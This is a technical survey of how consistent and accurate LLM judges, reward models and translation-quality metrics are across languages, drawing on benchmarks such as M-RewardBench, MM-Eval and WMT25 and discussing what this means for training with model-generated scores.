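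Asking GPT-4o to explain its marks raised its kappa on reading questions from 0.25 to 0.32. Describing in detail what each mark meant did not consistently help. Yes-or-no verdicts were usually more consistent than marks out of 5, partly because Fleiss' kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. But coarser verdicts have a drawback in training, because if a judge gives every answer in a GRPO group a "yes", all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

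### The same preference pairs in 23 languages

Fu and Liu tested only correct answers. The main parallel test of preference labels is M-RewardBench. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built it by using Google Translate to translate an English benchmark of 2,870 preference pairs, covering chat, safety and reasoning, into 23 languages. They then had people check the translations and removed prompts with several errors or with ideas too specific to English.

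All the evaluators did worse on average in other languages than in English. The drop was about 3 points for LLM judges, and more than 8 points both for trained reward models and for DPO-trained models whose own probabilities served as scores. The largest drop was over 13 points. GPT-4 Turbo, the best evaluator, chose the better answer 83.5% of the time on average, ranging from 81.9% in Farsi to 85.2% in French. A small reward model, URM-Llama-3.1-8B, varied more, from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish.

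An evaluator can be equally accurate in two languages and still make its mistakes on different response pairs. Gureja and colleagues therefore also compared each evaluator's choices with its own choices in English. Every evaluator changed some choices when the language changed. Llama 3 70B changed fewer than Gemma 2 9B did, although it was less accurate overall (71.8% against 76.6%). Most of the changes were in open-ended chat, with fewer in reasoning and safety, where the right choice is easier to verify.

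Translation quality probably explains part of the gap with English. When the researchers replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, NLLB 3.3B, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points, similar to the LLM judges' average drop from English. Translations better than Google's might therefore narrow the gap further.

The English preference labels may also not hold in other languages. Native speakers agreed with the original English preference on 80% of a sample in Spanish, 84% in Hindi and 87% in Indonesian. After filtering and revision, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. Most disagreements were about safety, where annotators had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers discussed these cases with the annotators and updated the labels, so the final figures are not a fully independent check. M-RewardBench includes no language from sub-Saharan Africa, and its lower-resource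 languages, such as Hebrew and Indonesian, have far more text than Yoruba or Maasai.

### Higher scores for lower-resource languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark but had evaluators score each answer separately. On a scale from 1 to 5, four LLM judges' scores for the same content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest scores, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Four reward models showed a similar pattern, and the correlation between a language's score and its share of web text was −0.81. The newer GPT-4.1-mini showed gaps of about 0.6 points.

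This is the language offset from the score model above, and it barely affects pairwise accuracy. On safety questions, one reward model chose the better answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But with a single cut-off for both languages, it passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A developer who used such a cut-off to filter training data would keep too many bad answers in some languages.

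Zhou and colleagues link the higher scores to uncertainty, since evaluators tended to give higher scores to text that the underlying model predicted less well. Language still affected scores after they controlled for uncertainty. A preference for translated text might also contribute. The non-English texts came from Google Translate, although Zhou and colleagues describe them as professional human translations. If judges favour machine-translated text most in low-resource languages, as GPT-4o did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, this would produce much the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would require texts that native speakers wrote or translated.

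### When good and bad answers get similar scores

Shifting all scores by the same amount doesn't change how answers rank. A bigger problem for training is a judge that can tell good answers from bad in English but gives both a middling score in another language. *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) checked for this problem in 122 languages, using human-translated reading-comprehension tests. The good answer to each prompt was a test whose passage, question and answer choices belonged together. The bad answer combined these parts from different tests, an error that a competent reader should easily notice.

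GPT-4, the open judge Prometheus 2 and a Skywork reward model all separated good tests from bad ones less clearly in languages with less text, scoring bad tests too high and good tests too low. Prometheus 2 gave one intact test a 5 out of 5 in English but a 1 in Malayalam, where it called the question "disconnected from the passage". It gave a mixed-up test a 1 in English but a 5 in Amharic, where it praised the passage for supporting the question.

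Son and colleagues summarise this in a language consistency index. For each language they take the average score of good answers minus the average score of bad ones, divide it by the largest such gap in any language, and average the results:

index = average over languages of (gap in that language / largest gap)

Suppose a judge gives good tests 5 and bad tests 1 in English, but 3.5 and 2.5 in Amharic. The gaps are 4 and 1. Dividing each gap by 4 gives 1 and 0.25, and the index for these two languages is their average, about 0.63. A perfectly consistent judge scores 1. GPT-4 and the other commercial judges scored close to 0.8 or above, while open judges and reward models had difficulty scoring above 0.6.

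The index does not detect a language offset, because adding a point to every Amharic score leaves the gap unchanged. It also gives a perfect score to a judge that separates good from bad equally poorly in every language. In the score model above, the index compares b, the amount by which the score rises with quality, across languages. Prometheus 2's Malayalam and Amharic scores suggest large random errors as well as a small b. If so, GRPO would amplify the noise.

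The rest of MM-Eval consists of 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, including Basque, Galician and Swahili. Much of it is not translated from English. The best of 12 evaluators chose the better answer 76% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 75% of the time. On questions about language itself, such as which words rhyme, accuracy was 12.8% lower in low-resource languages than in English, and on safety it was 18.4% lower. On mathematics, accuracy was higher in low-resource languages, probably because the model that wrote the solutions made more obvious mistakes in them. This is a good reason to hold the content fixed, since otherwise a judge can score higher in one language just because the test is easier in that language.

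Son and colleagues argue against translating whole benchmarks. They ranked five reward models by how well each picked a correct solution from 32 attempts at multilingual mathematics problems. The models' ranking on MM-Eval closely matched this ranking (R² of 0.85), but their ranking on M-RewardBench did not. Results from only five models and one task are weak evidence for preferring one benchmark over the other.

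### Newer judges

The models in these 2024 benchmarks are now well behind the best. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, November 2026) tests newer judges on parallel data. The judges assessed 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages, each shown once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one, so a judge could not look consistent simply by accepting everything. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, outputs the probability of each verdict instead of text, and cost about a thirtieth as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 on this task.

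| Judge | Correct verdicts | Same verdict as in English | Fleiss' kappa across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 96.1% | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 89.6% | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.9% | 85.7% | 0.63 |

Jev gave the same verdict as in English 77.5% of the time in Yoruba and 96.8% of the time in Albanian, though the dataset classes both languages as low-resource. Across the low-resource group, 10.5% of its verdicts were right in English but wrong in the other language, while only 1.4% were wrong in English but right in the other language. In most of the new errors, Jev accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English. GPT-6.1 rarely did this, and the published figures imply that it matched its English verdicts about 97% of the time even in low-resource languages. Qwen's new errors were mostly rejections of correct answers that it had accepted in English.

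Accepting wrong answers is riskier in training, because a model can learn to produce whatever kind of wrong answer the judge accepts in Yoruba.

GPT-6.1's result is a large improvement on the judges of 2025, but exam questions suit a strong model because it can work out the answer itself. Liu and colleagues also tested the judges on MENLO, a set of open-ended answers in 47 language varieties with human ratings. Each judge's marks had a Spearman correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings. The judges chose the answer that people had rated higher in 72% to 75% of pairs, and GPT-6.1 did slightly worse than the other two, even though its verdicts on exam questions were the most consistent.

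### Does the language of the instructions matter?

A developer can write the judge's instructions in English or in the language of the answer, and the choice makes a large difference to some judges. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested nine prompting strategies, including worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and instructions in the target language, on four open models (Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen2.5). The texts covered 27 languages, 18 of them in the study's lowest-resource group, and the judges produced 1.07 million scores.

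The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the prompting strategy for 1.2%. The combination of the two accounted for a further 5.6%, so a strategy that raised one judge's scores could lower another's. Language accounted for 4.3%. On translation alone, language accounted for 32.5%, but this fell to 3.0% when a dataset of real machine translations into African languages was excluded. Most of the 32.5% probably came from real differences in translation quality.

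When the instructions were in the target language, Gemma scored the same texts 0.83 points higher on average, and Aya scored them 0.32 lower. The two Qwen judges' scores dropped by 0.20 and 0.10. Aya's scores fell most in Yoruba (by 2.16 points), Hausa (1.56) and Swahili (1.20). Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some languages, so translation errors may have contributed to these drops. They can't be the whole explanation, because the same Yoruba instructions raised Gemma's scores by 0.76 and barely affected either Qwen model's.

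Most of the texts were human-written references, which should get high marks. Average scores for question answering and for reference translations were above 4.5 out of 5, so the strategies had little room to differ. Scores were lower and more spread out when the judges rated real system outputs. Aya's average fell from 4.35 to 3.68 and its standard deviation doubled. The study's effects could therefore be larger or smaller on the mixed-quality answers a model produces in training.

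The judges also disagreed about which strategies gave the highest scores. On translation, the average correlation between two judges' rankings of the strategies was 0.46 in high-resource languages and 0.04 in the lowest-resource group. The correlations in the two groups between them were 0.02 and 0.39, so the decline was not steady. These figures are noisy because each ranking covers only seven strategies and the middle groups contain few languages. Even so, they give developers little reason to assume that a prompt that works for one judge in French will work for another in Igbo.

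Human ratings show whether a change in scores is an improvement. On 12,565 machine translations involving African languages, the judges' Spearman correlations with human scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.46. Under the normal model used earlier, such judges would order about 57% to 65% of pairs correctly. Switching from English instructions that named the target language to instructions in that language raised Gemma's correlation from 0.41 to 0.46 and lowered Aya's from 0.33 to 0.22. Their average scores moved in the same directions. Telling the judge to act as a professional translator gave the best average correlation, 0.48, but that figure also includes two English datasets.

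Jev was much less sensitive to the language of its instructions. In tests by Liu and colleagues, translating them into 22 languages lowered its accuracy on exam questions from 89.4% to 89.2% and lengthened the average input by 13.5%. English instructions are a reasonable default, but Gemma's results show why developers should also test translated instructions on the judge they plan to use.

Another option is to translate the answer into English before judging it. Asking the judge to translate first gave the lowest average correlation with human ratings among the strategies that Mehrabi and colleagues highlight. Translation also removes some of what the judge should measure, such as whether the original Yoruba was fluent. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared scores for translated answers with scores for the originals. The scores were close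 in high- and mid-resource languages but differed somewhat in Zulu, possibly because the translation lost information.

### Stable and unstable criteria in Finno-Ugric languages

A judge's consistency may also depend on what it assesses. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same specifications, such as the industry and the customer's problem. GPT-5-mini scored 100 dialogues per model in each language, and the researchers checked whether the six models ranked in the same order in all three languages.

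Rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were similar across these languages, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.7 or higher. For coherence, meaning whether the conversation makes sense as a whole, Chung and Freienthal report almost no agreement, with a τ of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. Rankings also changed a lot when the judge tested whether the model had followed its original specifications by working them out from the dialogue. Chung and Freienthal conclude that judges can compare grammar and fluency across these languages but need separate calibration in each language to assess coherence.

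The coherence result is doubtful because the paper's average coherence scores put the six models in nearly the same order in every language. At most two of the 15 model pairs could have swapped places between any two languages, which would mean a τ of at least 0.73. The top three models also scored between 2.89 and 2.99 out of 3, so tiny differences decided their order. The result for recovering the specifications is more secure, because the models' order by average score does change between languages. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.36 in Finnish and 0.75 in Hungarian.

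Even if the ranking really changed, the judge might not be the cause. The models wrote new dialogues in each language, so the content could differ between languages, unlike in a parallel-data test. A model may also follow instructions better in Hungarian than in Finnish. Chung and Freienthal acknowledge that they can't fully rule out such differences.

Their other checks are useful but narrower. Translating the judge's instructions into Estonian changed its scores by less than 0.05. Five other judges gave nearly the same results as GPT-5-mini on the Finnish dialogues, so the findings there probably don't depend on the choice of judge. Three native speakers read 100 Estonian dialogues and found most of them coherent but unnatural, with an overly formal tone and phrases that seemed translated from English. Agreement among the three was modest (kappa of 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency).

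### Combining several verdicts

Combining verdicts might cancel out some of a judge's mistakes if those mistakes differ from one language or model to another. Fu and Liu took a majority vote of Llama, Qwen and Aya as a cheaper alternative to GPT-4o. In eight of ten comparisons, the vote was more consistent across languages than the least consistent of the three judges, often by a wide margin. On yes-or-no verdicts about reading questions, for example, kappa was 0.32 for the vote and 0.07 for the least consistent judge.

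However, the vote beat the most consistent of the three judges in only two of the ten comparisons. Voting protects a developer who can't tell which judge is worst, but one who can run a parallel-data test would usually do better to pick the best single judge. Voting also can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

Another option is to combine the same judge's verdicts across languages. In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B translate each question and answer into other languages and judge every version, then took the majority verdict. Voting lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 49.0% on a causal-reasoning test, where guessing would give 50%, and from 67.0% to 50.4% on a test of what pronouns refer to. It raised accuracy by about one point on four other tests. Poor translations by such a small model may explain the falls.

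Fu and Lu got better results by showing the judge its own conflicting verdicts and the reasons behind them, then asking it to judge again, for up to three rounds. Accuracy rose to 63.4% on causal reasoning and 72.9% on pronouns. The gains on causal reasoning were larger in low- and mid-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The method also helped stronger judges, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the causal-reasoning test from 85.5% to 88.6%.

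After the third round, the verdicts kept becoming more consistent across languages, but accuracy began to fall. A developer who kept adding rounds to maximise consistency would have made the judge less accurate.

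## What does translation quality estimation show about scores in distant languages?

Translation metrics become less reliable in languages far from their training data, some much more than others. In Bhojpuri, several widely used metrics barely agree with each other. Most of them still track human scores somewhat, but the quality estimation (QE) metric CometKiwi is close to chance at ranking individual translations. In Maasai, the trained QE metrics ranked translation systems no better than a control without access to the translations.

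Translation is the best-measured use of model-generated scores because people have rated machine translations for years. WMT, an annual conference with a translation competition, has collected human scores from 0 to 100 since 2017. By 2023 its data covered 37 translation directions, including English into Hausa, Gujarati and Inuktitut (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*). Researchers train metrics on these scores and test them against scores from later years. Most of these languages have no comparable record of human scores for chat answers.

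### How the metrics work

COMET starts from a multilingual encoder, usually XLM-RoBERTa, which its developers pretrained on text in 100 languages. The encoder turns the source, the translation and a human reference into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A small network on top converts the vectors into a quality score. Developers train the system on translations that people have scored, so as to minimise

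loss = average of (predicted score − human score)²

Fitting a model to numerical targets in this way is called regression. The metric can score translations in a language without human scores to train on, provided the encoder gives similar vectors to sentences that mean the same thing. That is least likely in a language with little or no text in the encoder's training data.

CometKiwi is a QE metric because it scores a translation using the source text but no reference. Its 2022 version was trained on the same human scores as COMET-22, that year's COMET model. xCOMET both scores a translation and marks its errors, with or without a reference. Google's MetricX is another regression model. Google built the 2025 version from its language model Gemma 3 12B and trained it on human scores from 2015 to 2023.

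GEMBA, by contrast, is a prompt that asks a general language model to rate a translation, which makes it a kind of LLM judge. It doesn't learn from human scores, so it can't inherit gaps in them. But it depends on how well the underlying model handles the language, which is hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI, for example, doesn't publish a list of the languages GPT-4.1 supports.

### Metrics that stop agreeing

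The organisers of the WMT25 translation task needed automatic scores to choose which systems people would rate. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) combined CometKiwi, xCOMET, MetricX and two GEMBA judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A). They also calculated the Pearson correlation between each pair of metrics, using about 14,000 paragraph scores per language pair. The table shows six of the ten metric pairs.

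| Metrics compared | Czech–Ukrainian | English–Marathi | English–Bhojpuri | English–Maasai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi and xCOMET | 0.794 | 0.179 | 0.030 | 0.124 |
| GPT-4.1 and xCOMET | 0.573 | 0.034 | −0.008 | −0.085 |
| MetricX and xCOMET | 0.710 | 0.320 | 0.194 | 0.533 |
| CometKiwi and GPT-4.1 | 0.600 | 0.622 | 0.093 | 0.325 |
| CometKiwi and MetricX | 0.696 | 0.785 | 0.517 | 0.403 |
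| GPT-4.1 and MetricX | 0.654 | 0.595 | 0.428 | 0.096 |

There are too many scores for chance to explain the drop. In Bhojpuri and Marathi, the drop mostly involves xCOMET. The other metrics agree about as well in Marathi as in Czech–Ukrainian, and several still agree moderately in Bhojpuri, although CometKiwi and GPT-4.1 do not. In Maasai, no single metric stands out as clearly.

These figures measure disagreement between metrics, so they don't show which metric is wrong. If two metrics make independent errors, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with true quality:

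r(metric 1, metric 2) = r(metric 1, quality) × r(metric 2, quality)

A correlation of 0.03 could therefore mean that both metrics are poor, with a correlation of about 0.17 each, or that one is good (0.7) and the other nearly useless (0.04).

A high correlation is also ambiguous, because two metrics can correlate by making the same errors. CometKiwi and xCOMET belong to the same family and were trained on overlapping data, so shared errors may account for some of their 0.794 correlation in Czech–Ukrainian.

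### Agreement with human scores

Human scores can show which metrics are accurate. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared dozens of metrics with human scores in 16 language pairs. In most pairs, two annotators independently rated each translation from 0 to 100. The main results use the first annotator's scores.

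The results tables call the figures correlations, but they are closer to the pairwise accuracy defined earlier. For ranking systems, Lavie and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy, which takes into account how confident each ranking is:

soft pairwise accuracy = 1 − average of |p(human) − p(metric)|

Here p is the p-value from testing whether one system is better than another. If the human scores give a p-value of 0.02 and the metric's scores give 0.40, the metric loses 0.38 on that pair even if it ranks the same system higher.

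For individual translations, they compared different systems' versions of the same paragraph and counted how often the metric and the annotator agreed on which was better, or agreed that the two were tied. DPO and GRPO rely on the same kind of comparison.

| Metric | Uses a reference | Czech–Ukrainian: systems | Czech–Ukrainian: translations | Bhojpuri: systems | Bhojpuri: translations | Maasai: systems |
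|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (2022) | No | 0.572 | 0.456 | 0.473 | 0.468 | 0.422 |
| MetricX-25-QE | No | 0.752 | 0.511 | 0.661 | 0.565 | 0.479 |
| GEMBA-v2 | No | 0.850 | 0.500 | 0.720 | 0.593 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | No | 0.847 | 0.404 | 0.777 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.764 | 0.517 | 0.712 | 0.611 | – |
| chrF | Yes | 0.707 | 0.490 | 0.847 | 0.665 | – |
| Source-only control | No | 0.475 | 0.169 | 0.482 | 0.141 | 0.546 |

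The control predicts a score from the source text alone, so it gives every translation of a paragraph the same score and treats every pair as a tie. It therefore agrees with the annotator only on the pairs of translations that the annotator scored as ties, which were 14% of pairs in Bhojpuri. CometKiwi agreed with the annotator on 46.8% of all pairs, while a metric that picked winners at random would agree on about 43%, or half of the 86% that were not ties.

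The same reasoning gives an upper limit on how often a metric correctly orders two translations when the annotator saw a difference between them. For CometKiwi, the limit is 54% in Bhojpuri (0.468 / 0.859) and 55% in Czech–Ukrainian. So CometKiwi was almost equally poor in both language pairs, even though its correlation with xCOMET was 0.794 in one and 0.030 in the other. The comparison isn't exact because Kocmi and colleagues used a larger version of CometKiwi, but it shows that agreement between metrics can be a poor guide to their accuracy. In Bhojpuri, the limits are 66% for MetricX and 69% for GEMBA.

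Another control scored the translation without using the source. In Bhojpuri it reached 0.463 on individual translations, almost the same as CometKiwi, so there is little sign that CometKiwi gained from comparing the Bhojpuri text with the English. A reward that doesn't use the source can't penalise a fluent translation for having a different meaning.

COMET-22 was trained on the same human scores as CometKiwi but also uses a human translation as a reference. It scored 0.14 higher than CometKiwi on individual Bhojpuri translations and 0.06 higher in Czech–Ukrainian. The two metrics use different encoders, so the reference may not account for the whole difference. In Bhojpuri, MetricX scored almost the same with a reference (0.560) as without one (0.565).

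The Bhojpuri results don't depend on one annotator. Against the second annotator's scores, CometKiwi reached 0.469 on individual translations and MetricX about 0.56. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), a newer analysis of the WMT25 data, found that Bhojpuri annotators agreed with each other substantially more than with any of four LLM judges, in every type of text. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, none of which is among the strongest models now available, so a newer judge may do better.

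Lavie and colleagues tested how well xCOMET locates errors, but didn't report its score agreement. They measured error location with F1, which falls when a metric misses errors or marks correct text as wrong. In Bhojpuri, the smaller xCOMET model had an F1 of 6.0% against the first annotator, while the second annotator had 57.4%. In Czech–Ukrainian, the figures were 6.9% and 28.3%. The model was poor at finding errors in both, but the gap between it and the second annotator was much larger in Bhojpuri.

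### Why the Maasai results are hard to read

The table leaves out individual Maasai translations because nearly every metric scored 0.489, probably because the annotator scored about 49% of pairs as ties. Each metric was given the tie threshold that maximised its score, and for most metrics that meant calling every pair a tie. A metric that ordered 90% of the other pairs correctly but couldn't recognise ties would score only 46%, so it too would score higher by calling every pair a tie. The 0.489 therefore doesn't show whether a metric can distinguish a better Maasai translation from a worse one. Against the second annotator's scores, every metric listed above that ran on Maasai scored 0.673.

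The system rankings are more informative, though noisy. CometKiwi and MetricX agreed with the first annotator less than the source-only control did, and with the second about as much or slightly more. Of the listed metrics, GEMBA agreed best with the first annotator (0.682, compared with 0.610 for GPT-4.1), but GPT-4.1 was clearly ahead with the second (0.695, compared with 0.558 for GEMBA). Prompted judges probably provide some information about Maasai, but the human scores are too unstable to show which judge is best.

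WMT25 included SSA-MTE, a test set of about 12,800 human scores covering 11 language pairs from sub-Saharan Africa. Most metrics had a Spearman correlation below 0.4 with the human scores, and on Portuguese–Emakhuwa, a language pair from Mozambique, correlations fell to about 0.1. Under the normal model used earlier, correlations of 0.4 and 0.1 correspond to ordering about 63% and 53% of pairs of translations correctly. MetricX-25 was the strongest trained submission, but chrF did about as well.

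### Why the organisers used only chrF++ for two languages

The organisers ranked systems for Bhojpuri and Maasai by chrF++ alone, partly because they lacked evidence that the usual metrics work in those languages. The correlations between those metrics were also among the lowest in the test, and high-quality human references were available. Marathi had similarly low correlations but no references, so the organisers had to keep using the learned metrics there.

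chrF++ needs no training and no knowledge of the language. It breaks the translation and the reference into sequences of one to six characters and one or two words, then combines two shares:

chrF++ = 5PR / (4P + R)

P is the share of the translation's sequences that also appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that appear in the translation. R counts more, which penalises missing content. Scores usually run from 0 to 100.

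Its weakness is that it compares spelling, not meaning. If the reference is the correct Swahili translation from the first example, "Chemsha maji kabla ya kuyanywa", the wrong translation, which says to boil the water after drinking it, gets about 71 because most of the characters are the same. A correct translation with a different word order, "Kabla ya kunywa maji, yachemshe", gets about 43. Averages over many paragraphs hide these scoring errors, but training uses the individual scores.

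Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have repeatedly found chrF++ to correlate poorly with human judgments. The later human scores for Bhojpuri nevertheless support their choice of chrF++, since chrF, the same metric without word sequences, beat every QE metric in the table at ranking both systems and individual translations. Maasai had no equivalent test because the references weren't ready when the metric evaluation began.

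The good result in Bhojpuri also depended on good references. Lavie and colleagues compared two groups of language pairs, one in which the human reference outranked every system and one in which it ranked fairly low. chrF's average accuracy at ranking systems was 0.15 lower in the second group, while GPT-4.1's was 0.03 lower. A developer can use chrF as a reward only for source texts that already have a human translation, and such translations are scarce in most low-resource languages.

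### How a narrow range of quality lowers a correlation

A metric's correlation with human scores also falls when the translations are of similar quality, as in the earlier example of a model's answers to one prompt. If the correlation is r on one test set, and the metric's error stays the same on another set where quality varies k times as much, the correlation there is

r′ = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

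If r = 0.7 and quality varies a third as much, r′ is 0.31. Agreement between metrics falls even more. Two such metrics with independent errors would have a correlation of 0.49 with each other on the first test set and 0.10 on the second, although neither metric had changed.

A narrow range of quality can't explain the Bhojpuri results. The 35 systems there had chrF++ scores from 2.3 to 40.6, so their quality probably varied widely. A narrow range would also have lowered the correlation between CometKiwi and MetricX, which was still 0.517 on the same paragraphs.

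If anything, the wide range made the metrics look better in Bhojpuri. Most metrics in the table judged individual translations more accurately there than in Czech–Ukrainian, and chrF's accuracy rose from 0.490 to 0.665. A plausible reason is that some systems wrote Bhojpuri so badly, or mixed in other languages so heavily, that many comparisons were easy, since the metrics are unlikely to handle Bhojpuri better than Ukrainian. Fewer comparisons would be this easy in training.

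Almaghout and colleagues found remarkably low agreement between the two annotators' scores for Maasai translations, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. A narrow range of scores may be part of the reason. The annotators often marked a whole translation as an error, and their error marks matched closely, with an F1 of 93%. If both also gave most translations very low scores, the remaining differences would be mostly noise, and alpha would be low even though they agreed that the translations were bad.

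### Possible causes of the lost agreement

Five explanations are plausible: the language is missing from the encoder's pretraining data, it is missing from the human-score data, the metric handles its script or tokenisation badly, its words have many forms, or it is distant from the languages in the training data. Bhojpuri and Maasai are missing from both XLM-RoBERTa's 100 languages and the WMT scores that Zouhar and colleagues list, so results from these two languages can't distinguish between the first two explanations. Other languages in the WMT25 data help narrow down the five explanations.

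Swedish, Greek, Vietnamese and Farsi also have no human scores in that WMT list, but XLM-RoBERTa's pretraining data includes them. CometKiwi and xCOMET correlate at 0.64 to 0.83 in all four languages. Missing human scores alone therefore don't make the metrics disagree, although the metrics could still agree on wrong scores.

Missing pretraining data could explain why xCOMET disagrees with the other metrics in Bhojpuri and Maasai. It can't be the whole explanation, because xCOMET also disagrees with them in Marathi, which is in the pretraining data of its encoder, XLM-RoBERTa. The amount and quality of the pretraining text in a language may matter more than whether the language was included at all.

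Serbian provides a nearly direct test of whether script affects the correlations between metrics, because WMT25 included it in both Cyrillic and Latin script. None of the ten correlations differed by more than 0.10 between the scripts. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since only the Cyrillic version had human references and the systems translated into each script separately. Both scripts are also common online, so the result may not hold for a rare script. But script can't explain the low correlations in Maasai, which uses Latin letters. In Hindi, which shares the Devanagari script with Bhojpuri and Marathi, CometKiwi and xCOMET still have a correlation of 0.443.

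A tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed list, and it often splits unfamiliar languages into many short pieces that carry little meaning. The WMT25 correlations can't isolate this effect, because it depends on both the script and the pretraining data. Complex word forms alone don't seem to be enough to explain the correlations. Estonian and Turkish both build long words from many parts, but the correlation between CometKiwi and xCOMET is 0.720 in Estonian and 0.649 in Turkish.

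The trained QE metrics were somewhat better at ranking systems in Bhojpuri than in Maasai. Distance from the training languages could explain this, since Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi, while Maasai has no close relative among XLM-RoBERTa's languages. However, the Maasai scores are less reliable, and a metric may accept Hindi as good Bhojpuri because the two languages are so similar.

All of these comparisons except the Serbian one are between languages that differ in several ways at once. Zouhar and colleagues ran a cleaner test of why metrics score some languages higher than others by training two copies of a metric that differed in only one respect.

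### Offsets between languages

Average human scores in the WMT data, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, range from 0.51 for German–Czech to 0.91 for Hindi–Bengali. Much of this variation comes from differences between the systems that took part. A metric trained on the data may also learn to predict low scores in some languages.

Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET after removing either the lowest-scored or the highest-scored quarter of the English–Chinese translations from its training data, then scored the same new translations with each version. The average Chinese score was 0.789 after removing the lowest quarter and 0.751 after removing the highest. The same experiment on English–German gave 0.790 and 0.765. Removing the low Chinese scores also raised the average German score, from 0.770 to 0.783. The translations were identical each time, so the training scores alone caused these shifts.

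For this reason, Lavie and colleagues expect trained metrics to underrate translations into low-resource languages. The average human score was 0.51 for English–Gujarati and 0.84 for English–German. The underrating they expect is the opposite of the pattern among the LLM judges described earlier, which gave lower-resource languages higher scores. A developer who combines both types of score can't assume that the same correction will work for each.

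These offsets cancel when training compares translations into the same language, and so does the tendency to score a translation partly by how difficult its source looks. Zouhar and colleagues showed this tendency with empty translations, which got different scores depending on the source.

### Wrong-language and empty translations

An offset doesn't cancel if a model can switch languages, and COMET penalises some switches very little. In an English–Ukrainian test, Ukrainian translations averaged 0.832, Russian translations 0.807, Chinese translations 0.540, and random Ukrainian sentences 0.472. Translating into Russian, a related language, therefore lowered the average by only 0.025, far less than using unrelated Ukrainian text did. COMET used a Ukrainian reference in this test, but CometKiwi has no reference or other indication of the intended language.

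Almaghout and colleagues found that naming the target language in the prompt, as GEMBA does, isn't enough to get reliable scores for closely related varieties. In the Egyptian Arabic test described earlier, about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic. Annotators agreed almost perfectly that these deserved zero, but the LLM judges gave them high scores despite an instruction to give zero for the wrong variety. The judges' agreement with the annotators was worse than chance. CometKiwi's accuracy at ranking systems in the same test was 0.140.

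Lavie and colleagues also tested whether metrics could flag catastrophic translations, meaning those that annotators scored below 10 out of 100. They chose the best cut-off for each metric after seeing the results, which inflates every metric's score. In Bhojpuri, the second annotator's F1 was 78%, compared with 61% for Claude 4, 58% for CometKiwi, 39% for GPT-4.1 and 36% for chrF. CometKiwi was therefore better at spotting very bad translations than at ranking the others, and the opposite was true of chrF. A developer could use one metric to filter out failures and another to rank the rest.

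CometKiwi gave even empty translations from German into English an average score of 0.537, compared with 0.794 for a real system's output. In 8 of 550 cases, the real translation scored lower than an empty one. Zouhar and colleagues recommend using a separate program to identify the language and setting the score to zero for any translation that is empty or in the wrong language. This depends on the program recognising the language, which may be difficult with close pairs such as Bhojpuri and Hindi.

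### Gender, domain and length

GAMBIT+, another WMT25 test set, measures gender bias on a large scale. Its source texts, in English, Finnish and Turkish, mention an occupation without giving the person's gender. Each text has two translations into a language with grammatical gender, one masculine and one feminine but otherwise identical. A fair metric would score them almost equally, but all the metrics tested showed a statistically significant difference. The average gap, after normalisation, was over 100% for UvA-MT and over 70% for rankedCOMET, but under 4% for several COMET variants that also use other translations of the source.

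Most metrics scored the masculine version higher, except in occupations such as nursing, midwifery and cleaning, where they often scored the feminine one higher. The gaps were larger for English sources and for translations into Arabic, Russian and Icelandic. This bias doesn't cancel in training, because a model can produce both versions for the same source, and one would then get a higher reward for no good reason. The 11 target languages didn't include Bhojpuri or Maasai, so the size of the bias in those languages is unclear.

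The type of text also affects reliability. Trained metrics do worse on types missing from their training data, and LLM judges vary across types too. In the study by Almaghout and colleagues, Gemini's agreement with annotators on literary texts was significantly higher than the annotators' agreement with each other in 4 of 12 language pairs, and significantly lower in 6. For social media posts, it was higher in 2 of 14 pairs and lower in 7. Scores may be particularly unreliable in low-resource languages, because the little text available often comes from a few domains, such as religion or news.

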